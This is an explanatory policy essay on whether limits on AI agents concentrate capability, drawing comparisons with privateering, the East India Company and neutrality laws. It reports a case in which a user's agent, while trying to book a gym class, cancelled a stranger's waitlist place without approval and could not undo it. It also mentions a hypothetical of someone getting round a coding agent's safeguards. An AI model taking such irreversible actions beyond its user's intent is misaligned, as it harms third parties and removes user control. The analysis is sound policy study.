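# Do limits on AI agents concentrate capability, and is that safer?

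## What is being restricted and what could become concentrated

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as running code, sending messages or spending money. People commonly build one by giving a large language model instructions and access to tools such as web search (PBS). Governments are considering rules for agents, such as liability for the harm they cause, licences, and limits on who may use the most capable models. Such rules may leave only a few large companies or states with capable agents. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026), a primer for lawmakers, describes the AI policy community as divided over whether centralising or decentralising AI does more to reduce harm.

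In August 2026 ABC News reported what may be the first known autonomous cyber attack in Australia, which targeted a gym's waiting list. A man whom the broadcaster called Andrew had asked his AI agent to book him into a popular class. The agent used Anthropic's Claude and ran on OpenClaw, open-source software that connects a language model to outside tools. According to The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist*, the agent found that the gym's booking software accepted reservations months further ahead than the gym allowed. Andrew was fourth on a waiting list and asked whether the agent could move him to the top. It replied that, while testing what the software permitted, it had already cancelled the booking of the person in first place, and that he was now third. Andrew told it to undo the change, but it could not. The software checked a user's authority before accepting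 a booking or a place on the list, but not before accepting a cancellation, so the agent could remove a stranger but not restore them.

Most of this rests on Andrew's account and his messages with the agent. Information Age, an Australian technology magazine, reported considerable public scepticism because he works for a company that sells AI products to other businesses. The security researcher Florian Roth objected that Andrew had asked for something no legitimate feature of the software provided, though in ABC's chronology the first cancellation came before the request. The Australian Signals Directorate, or ASD (2026), the government's cyber-security agency, treated the episode as specification gaming, in which an agent achieves its objective through a shortcut that conflicts with the user's intention. Its notice relies on the ABC report, so it does not independently confirm the events.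 The legal puzzle remains even if some details turn out to be wrong, because the sequence required only one missing check and an agent free to try things.

### Delegated autonomy and who answers for it

Andrew had given his agent delegated autonomy, which is permission for an AI system to choose and carry out actions for someone without approval of each step. He approved the goal and learned of the cancellation afterwards. Later he asked the same agent to report the flaw to the software company. This time it sent him a draft email and waited until he told it to go ahead. The model and tools were the same as before, and only the approval step was new.

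Autonomy in this sense is a matter of degree. Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief from a European think tank, sorts agents into five levels based on how broad their functions are, whether the user or the system determines when and how they act, and whether they work in a closed system or on the open web. Agents at the lowest level perform narrow, predefined tasks, while those at level 5 pursue open-ended goals with very little human intervention. Autonomy is separate from capability. A weaker model with a credit card and no supervision has more delegated autonomy than a very strong model that must wait for a signature before every payment. A government can therefore restrict autonomy without limiting capability. Interface expects that if courts held level 5 agents to a higher standard of care, developers might prefer to build level 3 or 4 agents with explicit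 control points, such as user approval for financial transactions.

When an agent does harm, somebody else has to answer for it, because "only a legal person can be liable at law," as the technology lawyer Hayden Delaney told ABC. In the gym case, Delaney said, this could be the user who set the task, the designer of the agent software, the developer of the model, or even the operator of the vulnerable booking system. Commercial agents often also have a deployer, a company that customises the agent and puts it into service. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* adds the cloud provider. Andrew was both user and deployer because he had set up the agent himself.

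Interface proposes that liability should follow control, as it does in British law on self-driving vehicles. When an authorised vehicle drives itself, the person in the seat is not criminally liable for the way it drives, and responsibility passes to the manufacturer or software developer. Under the proposal, users would be liable for agents at the lower levels, and developers would take on more of the liability at higher levels. The brief puts the start of this shift at level 3 in its summary but level 4 in its main text, an awkward inconsistency because the shift determines who pays. Andrew's agent chose its own steps on a live system, so it would sit towards the top of the scale, and more of the liability would fall on its two builders, Anthropic and the OpenClaw project. Interface would often hold such builders jointly responsible so that the victim doesn't have to work out which of them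 had control. The user would still bear some responsibility, since people who know that somebody else will pay have less reason to be careful.

### Four kinds of restriction

Liability is a legal duty to answer for harm, usually by paying compensation. Ordinarily the injured person must prove negligence, which means identifying a harm, showing that a particular party was responsible for it, and proving that reasonable care would have prevented it. The gym case is difficult at each step. The harm was a lost place in a queue, nobody appears to have told the person who lost it, and four parties could each blame another. Strict liability removes the last step, so whoever caused the harm must pay even if they were careful. Courts usually reserve it for abnormally dangerous activities, and Interface thinks only agents at level 5, and perhaps some at level 4, might carry that kind of risk. The law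 professor Ryan Calo told Axios that American courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law, at least if judges regard AI as socially useful. Negligence may still be easier for victims to prove than it looks. Anat Lior, another law professor, notes that if an autonomous car runs a red light, a court may infer fault from that fact alone, without examining the software.

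Either form of liability is a weak deterrent when the party at fault is judgment-proof, meaning it has too few assets to pay for the harm it might cause. One answer is compulsory insurance, as in the British scheme for self-driving vehicles, where the insurer compensates the victim promptly and then recovers the money from whichever party was best placed to prevent the accident. Under a similar scheme for AI agents, an operator would need to find a willing insurer before switching an agent on, so entry would depend on how insurers judged the risk.

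Licensing gives the state control over who may begin an activity, because they need its permission first. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, for example, requires a vehicle to be authorised before anyone may use it as a self-driving vehicle on the road. No comparable regime existed for agents when Interface published its brief, which left open whether level 5 agents should need authorisation in high-risk settings. Curl and Rozenshtein find prevention most valuable where harm is fast or impossible to reverse. But the regulator must predict harms in advance, which is hard for a technology with so many uses, and may forbid too much. Liability lets a society learn from what goes wrong, but the first victims are harmed before it does.

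Restricted access means releasing a model only to selected or verified users. A government can require it, or a developer can adopt it voluntarily. Identity checks on customers are a common method, and can screen out some bad actors while letting legitimate users through. They also require someone to monitor use at scale, and Curl and Rozenshtein warn that this job can fall to companies that lack the resources or incentive to do it well.

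### Ownership, access and permission

Capability is concentrated when few actors own, can use, or may lawfully deploy the most capable AI. This definition covers ownership, access and legal permission because people use "concentration" for all three, often without saying which they mean. Any one of them can change without the others. In April 2026 Anthropic cut Claude subscribers off from OpenClaw because of the cost of running it, which narrowed access but did not change the ownership of Claude or the law on agents. A law that allowed only licensed firms to run agents without step-by-step approval would narrow permission, but anyone could still use the same models to answer questions or draft letters. Similarly, when states abolished privateering, the practice of licensing private warships to capture enemy vessels, they withdrew a legal permission but let the shipowners keep their ships.

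Open-weight models complicate access rules because their trained parameters are public, so anyone with the hardware can run them. Closing accounts does not stop the thousands of people who have already copied a model from using it. A ban on deploying such a model would concentrate legal permission to use it, but access would remain widespread, at least among people willing to break the law.

One kind of concentration can also lead to another. Strict liability does not ban any activity or formally change ownership, access or permission. Interface reports that some scholars still expect it to deter smaller or less well-resourced firms, but notes that conclusive evidence is limited. If small firms leave the market for agents, the revenue they would have earned goes to other companies, and the ability to build models may eventually shift too. Curl and Rozenshtein add that the effect differs by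 layer of the industry. A rule may leave a handful of companies training models and still permit thousands of businesses to build products on top of them.

### How much a rule adds

The AI industry was concentrated before anyone wrote rules for agents. A developer at the frontier, the highest level of capability at a given time, must pay for enormous computing power and scarce specialist staff before it has any customers, but can then serve additional customers at a much lower cost. The developer with the most customers can spread the upfront cost across more of them. In a 2023 study cited by Curl and Rozenshtein, Jai Vipra and Anton Korinek found that the market for the most advanced models tends towards concentration and natural monopoly for reasons like this. The supply chain for advanced chips is also concentrated.

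Current rankings fit that picture, although someone always ranks first and rankings don't show how far ahead the leaders are. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models for the research group Epoch AI, and the two that led Epoch's capabilities index came from Anthropic and OpenAI. Leading developers may also be able to widen their lead. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) mentions a heavily redacted study by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, according to which AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. If that is right, the company with the best model has a tool its competitors lack for building the next one.

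It is therefore useful to compare how concentrated capability would be with a rule and without it. Suppose that five companies can afford to train a frontier model and that a licensing law drives one of them out. The law accounts for the loss of that one company, and market costs account for the rest of the concentration in ownership. If the same law also stops ten thousand small businesses from running agents on the remaining four companies' models, its effect on permission is far larger than its effect on ownership, and a count of frontier developers would not show this. The benefits should be measured the same way. If regulators find four companies easy to supervise, the law's benefit is only the difference between supervising four and supervising five.

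Such a rule matters more as agents become able to do more work alone. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) defines METR's standard measure, the 50% time horizon, as the time humans take to complete software tasks that an AI solves with 50% probability. In January, METR (2026) estimated that this horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. According to The Next Web, the length of task that an AI can finish alone rose from four seconds of human work in 2020 to about 12 hours by 2026. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure. The update adds tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original set and, according to Newsroom America, finds that some capabilities are still growing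 exponentially.

A 12-hour horizon means that an agent fails half the time on tasks that would take a skilled person 12 hours. It doesn't measure how long the agent runs, or mean that a user can leave it unattended for 12 hours. Equal multiples also don't represent equal progress. Fithian recomputed the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so a rise from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier to achieve than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This makes the early part of the trend somewhat less impressive, but doesn't affect recent gains, which lie above that range.

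Agents are weaker at judgement. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful, as Newsroom America reports. Hong found that none of the six models met Epoch's standard for an employee on real tasks from Epoch's own work. Agents can therefore do a great deal of checkable work alone and still choose badly when nobody has specified what counts as success. Requiring approval for each step would slow that work, but it is worthwhile because it can catch bad choices. Agents can also cause harm quickly, as Andrew's did in one evening through an unguarded function.

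### What "safer" means

Three tests define "safer" here. The first is oversight, or whether people outside a company can find out what its agents are doing and stop them. The second is abuse of power, or whether those who control capable agents use them against competitors, citizens or the regulator. The third is resilience, or whether everyone else can carry on when a model fails, or when somebody steals or attacks it. A rule can do well on one test and badly on another. Curl and Rozenshtein point out that with many developers, one may catch a fault that another has missed, and any single error is likely to do less damage; but many developers are also harder for a regulator to watch, and competition may push them to cut corners on safety.

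Some people want only a few supervised developers to hold the most capable agents, because they believe a government can inspect and restrain a handful of developers but could never do so with thousands. Their opponents think concentration is more dangerous, because those few developers may dominate everyone else and weaken the officials meant to control them. Others reject this choice and argue that rules on what agents may do, whoever runs them, could restrain capable AI without reducing the number of people who own, use or deploy it.

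## How states took force away from privateers, mercenaries and trading companies

The German sociologist Max Weber defined the state partly by its successful claim to a "monopoly of the legitimate use of physical force" in enforcing its order. Other people may still be violent, but only the state can make their violence lawful. In *Mercenaries, Pirates, and Sovereigns*, the political scientist Janice Thomson (1994) found that states have had a monopoly on force across borders only since about 1900. In the six centuries before that, there was an international market in force. Rulers licensed privateers, hired foreign mercenaries, and chartered trading companies that raised their own armies.

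Thomson distinguishes the authority to decide on violence from ownership of the means to carry it out. Private investors owned a privateer, but a state decided whose ships it could attack. A modern state owns and commands its navy. AI policy also separates ownership from permission.

At first, private violence brought rulers money and weakened their rivals without the expense of a large navy or a colonial administration. Rulers could also share in its successes and disown its failures. Later, though, privateers with no lawful work after a war often turned to piracy. Trading companies fought each other while their governments were at peace, and sometimes fought their own governments. Mercenaries threatened to pull neutral countries into other people's wars. The injured governments complained to the state the fighters had come from. Thomson argues that a state could not keep claiming a monopoly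 on violence at home while denying responsibility for violence launched from its territory, so states gave up the right to authorise it. Nobody planned the overall result, because governments dealt with each practice separately when it became a diplomatic problem.

The sociologist Charles Tilly had already explained how states came to control force inside their borders. Rulers needed soldiers and money for war, and to get them they had to defeat regional lords, private armies and town militias. They also had to grant property and political rights in return for taxes and other resources. Tilly's rulers did not set out to build national states either; the states were a by-product of fighting. Thomson accepts this account but thinks it explains only how much control states could exert. A government with a full treasury and a strong navy can suppress private warships, but it might prefer to keep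 using them. She attributes the decision to suppress them to pressure from other governments.

The two explanations are hard to weigh against each other because private violence disappeared only once, across the whole system of states. As Thomson acknowledges, this leaves no independent cases to compare. The end of privateering fits both explanations.

### The rules for a privateer in 1812

The United States had only eight seaworthy warships when it went to war with Britain in June 1812, as Tabarrok and Nowrasteh (2015) note in *Privateers! Their History and Future*. In its declaration of war, Congress authorised the president to issue letters of marque, government licences that made a privateer's captures lawful. Eight days later it passed *An Act concerning Letters of Marque, Prizes, and Prize Goods*, which set out the conditions.

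An applicant first gave the government a signed description of the ship, its armament and its intended crew, with the name and home of every owner. The owners and captain then gave a bond, a promise to forfeit $5,000 if they broke its terms, or $10,000 if the ship carried more than 150 men. At least two people with no interest in the ship had to guarantee it. Under the terms, everyone on board had to obey American law, treaties and the president's instructions. The owners also had to pay for any damage the crew did by breaking those rules, and surrender the licence if the president revoked it, which he could do at any time.

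Tabarrok and Nowrasteh estimate that fitting out a typical privateer cost about $25,000 before wage advances. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *The Law and Economics of An Act to Encourage Privateering Associations* (2025) gives about $40,000 for a ship used only for privateering. The smaller bond was therefore between an eighth and a fifth of the investment. Courts could also sell the ship to pay a judgment, so the owners could lose much more than the bond.

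As secretary of state, James Monroe signed instructions that defined where privateers could operate and how they should treat neutral and enemy ships, according to the museum James Monroe's Highland, whose collection includes *Instruction, privateers*. The government could change these rules during the War of 1812. After Britain repealed some of the trade restrictions that had led to the war, Monroe issued an *Additional Instruction to the public and private armed vessels* in August 1812, ordering them not to stop American merchant ships that were bringing British goods home in response to the repeal. That October, a privateer seized a ship off Georgia carrying British manufactured goods from Liverpool, and the dispute reached the U.S. Supreme Court as *The Thomas Gibbons*.

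Captains had to keep a daily journal of the ports they visited, the ships they met and the prizes they took. When they returned to an American port, they swore that the journal was true, and customs officers counted the guns and crew. The ship could not sail again without a new certificate. Naval officers at sea and American consuls abroad could demand the papers too. A captain who kept no journal, or wilfully falsified one, forfeited $1,000, half of which went to the informer, and the ship could lose its licence.

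A captured ship, or prize, did not yet belong to its captors. They had to send it to a friendly port, where nobody could unload or sell the cargo until a prize court had ruled. The court read the ship's papers and questioned those who had been on board. If the prize was enemy property, the court condemned it, which made the capture final. Under the 1813 *Act in addition to the act concerning letters of marque*, a federal marshal then had to auction it within sixty days. If the captors had acted without just cause, the court could order them to return the ship. If they had lacked even probable cause, the privateer's owners and captain could also owe damages.

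The Comet, owned by a group of wealthy Baltimore investors, received its licence eleven days after the declaration of war. In August 1812 its crew sighted the Hopewell, a British merchant ship with fourteen guns, carrying sugar, coffee, cotton and other goods from Surinam to London. In Tabarrok's account of the fight in *The rise, fall and rise again of privateers*, the Comet's crew fired a warning shot and called for the ship's papers. The Hopewell's captain, who reckoned his cargo would fetch £40,000, opened fire. He surrendered only after repeated broadsides.

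Taxes, duties and auctioneers' fees typically took half the value of a prize. The owners usually kept half of what remained, and the captain and crew divided the rest by shares. Captain Thomas Boyle's sixteen shares in the Hopewell earned him $1,686.24. An able seaman had two shares, worth $210.78, or about seven months' pay in other work. Congress set aside 2% of net prize money for wounded sailors and for the widows and orphans of the dead.

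This was a working system of licence and liability, and the courts did rule against captors. An American court held the first two American captures of the war invalid because the captains of the captured ships had not had a chance to learn that the war had begun. Britain had had more trouble half a century earlier, during the Seven Years' War, when British privateers seized some ships that British prize courts had only just released. In 1758, as insurers' losses mounted, the government set a minimum size for privateers and required a proper security. Thomson reports that these licensing rules drove out the small fishing boats, which were the worst offenders, and improved the conduct of the larger ships that remained.

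### Why privateering ended

Even law-abiding privateers did what was profitable, which was not always what the government wanted. A captain who was short of men or far from a friendly port could release a captured ship in return for a promise of ransom. Boyle did this at least four times during the war, for $5,000 each time. Ransoming saved him a long voyage but left the enemy with a ship that could carry more cargo. Congress outlawed ransoming in 1813 and offered privateers half the value of any armed British ship they destroyed.

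Tabarrok attributes the decline of privateering to the difficulty of paying for some naval work by the piece, as Ross recounts in *The Provision of Naval Defense in the Early American Republic*. Privateers' pay depended on the number and value of the ships they captured, an arrangement that suits jobs whose output is easy to measure. But a government also needed ships to protect its merchants, prevent invasions and carry armies, and it was hard to set a price for preventing an invasion. A navy could do all these jobs under orders, without a new bounty for each. Navies also had incentive problems. Ross describes how Captain Philip Broke of the Royal Navy weakened the blockade of Boston in 1813 to lure an American warship into a battle that made him famous but had little military significance.

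Navies also became easier to afford. Tabarrok and Nowrasteh point to better tax collection, which let governments maintain warships in peacetime, and to changes in technology. A few extra cannon could turn an eighteenth-century merchant ship into a raider, but later warships were increasingly unlike trading vessels. Privateers had also competed with navies for experienced sailors. British privateers offered better wages and conditions, and the law protected their crews from the press gangs that forced other sailors into the Royal Navy.

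The Declaration of Paris formally ended privateering on 16 April 1856, when seven powers were making peace after the Crimean War. Its first principle, in the text published by the International Committee of the Red Cross, is that "Privateering is, and remains, abolished". The second and third protect enemy goods on neutral ships and neutral goods on enemy ships, except for contraband (goods useful in war, such as weapons). The fourth makes a blockade binding only if there are enough ships to enforce it.

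Thomson describes the Declaration as a political deal. Britain gave up its practice of seizing enemy goods from neutral ships, which smaller naval powers had resented for decades. In return it got rid of privateers, the only serious threat to its supremacy at sea. Lord Palmerston, the prime minister, told Queen Victoria that Britain would gain because it had the most seaborne trade for privateers to attack, and its navy, the largest, could do whatever privateers did. The other signatories had little to lose, since France had the second-strongest navy and most of the rest did not traditionally use privateers. The signatories agreed that a country had to accept all of the principles or none. By March 1858, 42 of the 46 invited states had joined.

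### Marcy's objection

The United States refused to join the Declaration. *'That Moral League of Nations Against the United States'*, a chapter in a history of the ban, describes the Declaration as an attempt to isolate the Americans and then force them to accept the abolition of privateering. William Marcy, the secretary of state, replied in July 1856 with a diplomatic note, which Piggott (1919) reprints in *The Declaration of Paris 1856*. Marcy's note contains an early form of the argument that restrictions concentrate power among the already strong.

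If countries gave up privateers, Marcy wrote, "the dominion over the seas will be surrendered" to those that could afford large navies. He compared two countries with equally large and widespread trade, one of which had many more warships. Without privateers to face, the stronger country could use a small part of its fleet to contain the weaker one's navy and send the rest to destroy its trade. If the weaker country could use privateers, it could threaten its enemy's merchants in every sea, and both countries would have to spread out their warships to protect their own. Marcy thought the danger would be nearly as great if three or four powers shared naval superiority. A ban on privateers would also oblige the United States to build a large permanent navy, which it did not want. Marcy considered such navies, like large permanent armies, a threat to civil liberty and a temptation to start wars.

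Marcy did not accept that privateers were especially lawless. Naval crews shared in prize money too, so they had the same reason to be greedy, and a government was as responsible for its privateers as for its navy. A ban would also require somebody to decide which ships were privateers and which belonged to a navy. He expected the strongest naval powers to decide, because only they could enforce the decision.

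Marcy offered to accept the ban on behalf of the United States if the powers also agreed that warships could not seize private property at sea, apart from contraband. His rule would have limited what armed ships could do, whoever owned them, whereas the Declaration limited who could send them out. He argued that if the purpose was to protect civilians' property, it made no sense to let a navy take what a privateer could not. The idea had some support in Britain. *Autocratic Navies versus the Republican Navy*, a periodical article digitised by the Nineteenth-Century Serials Edition, supported his position. In 1860 a House of Commons committee also favoured exempting private property from capture, since Britain had more of it at sea than any other country.

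Marcy's position suited a country with many merchant ships and few warships. The position changed in the American Civil War, when the federal government had the stronger navy and the breakaway Confederate states licensed privateers. In 1861 the federal government tried unsuccessfully to join the Declaration. Britain and France would agree only on the understanding that its joining had no bearing on the war in the South, as the American minister in Paris reported in *Mr. Dayton to Mr. Seward*.

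This reversal does not show that Marcy was wrong about the ban's effect. Palmerston had privately made almost the same analysis, and he supported the ban because it would strengthen British naval supremacy, which Marcy thought undesirable. States generally kept to the ban. The United States promised to respect it in its 1898 war with Spain, and although Spain reserved the right to license privateers, neither side used them.

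### The East India Company

Letting one large organisation use force created a different problem. The English East India Company had a royal monopoly on trade with Asia, and it also had soldiers, made treaties and came to rule most of India. By the 1760s it was unclear who was sovereign there. The Company held Bombay under the authority of the Crown, Madras by agreement with Indian rulers, and Bengal by conquest. In the Carnatic, in the south, the official rulers stayed in power only as long as the Company allowed.

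Parliament began an inquiry in 1766. Some argued that no British subject could acquire sovereignty except on behalf of the nation, while the Company appealed to its property rights. Under an act of 1767, the government let the Company keep the revenues of its territories in return for £400,000 a year. This gave the state an interest in the profits of the organisation it was meant to control, and Thomson writes that people came to treat the Company as a permanent source of public revenue. By 1773 the Company could not pay and had to borrow £1.4 million from the government.

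The state took control in stages. From 1784 a board of the king's advisers supervised the Company's civil and military government, though not its trade, and sent orders to India in the Company's name. Lord Cornwallis complained in 1786 that ambiguity over sovereignty caused difficulties in every negotiation with other countries. In 1813 Parliament limited the Company's trading monopoly to tea and the China trade, and formally claimed sovereignty over the Company's territories for the Crown. France and the Netherlands recognised British sovereignty by treaty in 1814. The Company lost the rest of its monopoly in 1833 and continued only as an agency for governing India. After the Indian revolt of 1857, Parliament transferred the Company's territories and powers of government to the Crown in 1858.

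The British state therefore took about ninety years to get from the first inquiry to full control, even though it could legally withdraw the charter. The Dutch East India Company was even harder to discipline, because its directors sat among the town magistrates, in the admiralties and in the national assembly, the same bodies to which shareholders complained. This was an extreme case of regulatory capture, in which firms steer their regulator to their own advantage. The Dutch state took over the company's territories and debts only when the company went bankrupt in the 1790s.

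### Neutrality laws and private wars

Foreigners made up 20 to 30 per cent of a typical eighteenth-century army. Governments restricted foreign military service mostly by passing laws for their own citizens. In 1793, when Britain and France were at war, the French minister in Charleston recruited Americans to attack British ships. After Britain protested, Thomas Jefferson, then secretary of state, replied that the United States would compensate it for three captured vessels. He told France that commissioning Americans on American soil infringed US sovereignty. The Neutrality Act of 1794 prohibited people in the United States from enlisting for a foreign state, fitting out warships for one, or launching a military expedition against a country at peace with the United States.

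Thomson counts 49 states that passed permanent restrictions on foreign military service between 1794 and 1938. She doubts that the wish to stay neutral fully explains them. Only two of the twenty Latin American states in her comparison passed their laws during a war in the region. The laws also gave governments more authority over their own citizens, which may have been reason enough to pass them.

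Laws against private military expeditions were hard to enforce. In the 1850s William Walker, an American adventurer, took over Nicaragua with a private force and ruled it for eighteen months. Local officials in the United States often obstructed federal efforts to stop such expeditions, and juries refused to convict their leaders. Other governments were becoming less willing to accept weak enforcement as an excuse. During the Civil War the Alabama, a Confederate warship, left a British port and destroyed American vessels. In diplomatic papers published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, the British foreign secretary agreed in March 1862 that ineffective prohibitions did not excuse a friendly state for letting people within its borders break its promises. Britain passed a stricter law in 1870.

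### Attempts to bring back the letter of marque

The American Constitution still allows Congress to grant letters of marque, but Congress had not authorised a president to issue one since the Civil War, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Letters of Marque and Reprisal (Part 1)* (2025). Two bills introduced in 2025 would revive them. Representative Tim Burchett's Cartel Marque and Reprisal Authorization Act is aimed at drug cartels, and Representative David Schweikert's Scam Farms Marque and Reprisal Authorization Act is aimed at cybercriminals. Tabarrok and Nowrasteh had earlier suggested raising the reward for the most wanted terrorists from $25 million to as much as $500 million, which they expected to attract private pursuers. They also proposed that the United Nations Security Council license bounty hunters to pursue war criminals.

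A cyber privateer would be harder to supervise than the Comet. A prize court could examine the captured ship, its papers and its crew. Someone who breaks into a suspected criminal's server may have no comparable evidence to bring to court, and the server may turn out to belong to an innocent company.

Governments already have trouble controlling the private force they hire. The American military paid contractors to deliver supplies across Afghanistan, and they did so reliably with little help from its troops. But many of their local employees were paying insurgents not to attack the convoys, so some of the money may have gone to the enemy. Deniability also still appeals to governments. Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Mercenaries, Private Security, and the Civilian Cost of Outsourced Coercion* describes states that use private military companies to pressure rivals while distancing themselves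 from the consequences.

### How far the comparison with AI agents goes

A privateer's captain had something close to delegated autonomy. The government approved the purpose and set limits, and the captain chose which ships to chase and how, often for weeks without contact. Nobody could approve each capture in advance, so the law required a court to review it before the sale, when the ship could still be returned. A similar rule for AI agents would require approval only before steps that nobody could undo. Andrew's agent had no such checkpoint before it cancelled the stranger's gym booking. Even with this check, a prize court could not undo deaths in the fight.

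The rules on attribution would also carry over to AI agents. The government knew who owned each privateer, and the journal recorded what the captain had done. An agent could likewise have a registered operator and a log of its actions. A bond would provide some money for victims even if the operator could not pay damages. The Afghan convoys are a human version of specification gaming, which bonds and logs would help with only if somebody noticed it.

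The comparison between privateers and AI agents is weaker on enforcement. A privateer needed a ship, tens of thousands of dollars and often more than a hundred men, and it had to send its prizes into port to sell them lawfully, so officials could wait there. Software costs very little to copy, and an agent built on an open-weight model doesn't have to pass through any similar checkpoint. A licensing system for agents would need some other point of control, such as cloud providers, payment companies or the developers of closed models.

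The Declaration of Paris banned privateering but left merchant ships free to trade. Most uses of AI agents are peaceful too, and a ban on all agents would stop people from using them to book travel or write software as well as to attack computers. It would therefore restrict ordinary users far more than the Declaration did. A closer equivalent would ban particular activities, such as unauthorised hacking.

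The most important difference between privateering and AI is who has the capability. The states that abolished privateering in 1856 either had navies that could replace it, as Britain did, or had never relied on it much. Today private companies build the leading AI models. If a government stopped small operators from running agents, the capability would remain with a few firms such as Anthropic and OpenAI rather than pass to the government. The government would then have to supervise those firms, as Parliament had to supervise the East India Company.

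## The case for a few supervised holders

Supporters of capability concentration expect AI agents to let individuals do harm that once took the resources of a state. No government can watch every individual, so they would rather supervise five companies than millions of people. They can grant that bringing even one company under control may be slow, as it was with the East India Company, which took Parliament about ninety years.

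### Agents as weapons

Noah Smith's March 2026 essay *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?*, published on his blog Noahpinion, starts from the state's monopoly on force. If a private army could defeat the state, Smith writes, the state could no longer make laws or keep the public safe. Americans may therefore own guns but not nuclear bombs. Although the owner of one bomb couldn't defeat the US military, he could destroy a city and the military couldn't stop him.

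Smith thinks agents have brought AI into the same category. A chatbot could only explain to a person how to do something terrible, but an agent can carry out the steps. Smith imagines Eric, an angry teenager who gets round the safeguards on a coding agent and tells it to design a deadly virus with a long incubation period, then find a laboratory that will make it and post him a sample. Smith thinks governments have yet to regulate agents as weapons mainly because nobody has used one this way, just as people did not see airliners as weapons before September 2001.

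Eric also needs a laboratory that will make a dangerous virus for a stranger without checking the order. Companies that make DNA to order can screen for known pathogens and refuse to supply them, as Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang note in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a proposal for treating AI as a matter of national security. Requiring every such company to screen its orders might stop Eric without taking away anyone's agent. But a newly designed virus might not match any known pathogen, and an attack made entirely through software would not need a laboratory.

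Smith worries as much about AI companies as about teenagers. If a few of them controlled AI far more capable than any human, he writes, their chief executives would be warlords and governments would be subordinate to them. He draws on *Anthropic and Alignment*, which the technology analyst Ben Thompson wrote in Stratechery after Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Thompson argues that law binds only those who can be forced to obey it. His example is that the United States can bomb Iran but not North Korea, because North Korea has nuclear weapons. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea, and Thompson took the comparison literally. He reasons that if a private company built nuclear weapons and then dictated terms to the US military,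 the government would have reason to destroy it. He concludes that Anthropic must leave the final decisions to Congress and the president. Otherwise, he argues, it should expect the government to destroy the company or remove Amodei.

Thompson is predicting what states will do, not whether the result would be safe. He also doesn't want only a few holders. He thinks open-source AI is ultimately safer because the best defence against AI will be more AI, and that too many people have reasons to build competing models for a few responsible stewards to contain the technology. A government that fears a rival centre of power might even prefer fifty modest AI companies to two enormous ones. Thompson's argument supports state authority over whoever has the capability. Smith also needs Eric to justify keeping that capability from the public.

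### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a more general account of the danger from individuals in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided one by luck. An atomic bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult to produce. Bostrom imagines a world where anyone could instead cause a nuclear explosion with a battery, a metal object and two sheets of glass. Other scientists would rediscover the method, so governments could not keep it secret for long, nor could they confiscate all the glass and metal. Sooner or later people would use the method to destroy cities.

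According to Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing illegal acts, and there is no reliable way to solve global problems that touch on vital national interests. People's motives also vary widely, and a few people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global economic output that lasts over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

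Punishment does not deter people who are willing to die. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million is, which would be over 8,000 people worldwide. One remedy is to limit who can get the means to do harm. For example, governments could have "a small number of closely monitored providers" sell DNA synthesis as a service instead of letting anybody buy a synthesis machine. Restricting access to AI models applies the same approach.

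Limiting access works only while the dangerous technology needs something scarce. Once the ingredients are widely available, Bostrom sees no general protection except surveillance thorough enough for the police to intercept anyone who starts preparing an attack. He imagines everyone wearing a tag with cameras and microphones, which would cost $140 per person a year, or less than 1% of world output. For people who accept Bostrom's hypothesis, restricting the technology to a few supervised holders may be a milder option than surveillance of everyone.

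Some of the dangers Bostrom describes remain even with few holders. Two superpowers are enough for a catastrophe if a new weapon gives a decisive advantage to whichever strikes first. Preventing that would take strong global governance, which he warns could create a single point of failure. If a bad ideology captured a world government, there might be no other government left to show a better way. Bostrom doesn't say whether, overall, the protection would be worth this risk.

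Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, proposes a rough opposite of Bostrom's hypothesis. This "Friendly World Hypothesis" holds that technology is extremely unlikely ever to make the end of civilisation nearly inevitable, even with today's weak policing and global governance. Nielsen, a physicist, long assumed something like this but now takes Bostrom's hypothesis seriously. Expert intuition is a poor way to choose between the two. For example, Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry and knew explosives well, said that the atomic bomb would never go off.

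### How risk grows with the number of holders

Suppose, purely for illustration, that each holder of a dangerous capability independently has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe in any year. The chance that all n holders get through a year safely is 0.999ⁿ, so the chance that at least one causes a catastrophe is 1 − 0.999ⁿ. This is about 0.5% for 5 holders and 39% for 500. Over ten years, the chances rise to about 5% and 99%.

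The calculation assumes that the holders' failures are independent, that all holders are equally risky, and that every catastrophe is equally bad. Independence is doubtful if the holders use the same model, since they share its flaws. If half of each holder's risk came from a flaw that would affect all of them at once, the yearly chance of at least one catastrophe would be 22% for 500 holders and 0.3% for 5. If all the risk came from shared flaws, the chance would be 0.1% however many holders there were, though all of them might then fail together. Holders can also affect one another's risk. For example, five companies in a race may each take chances they would avoid without competitors.

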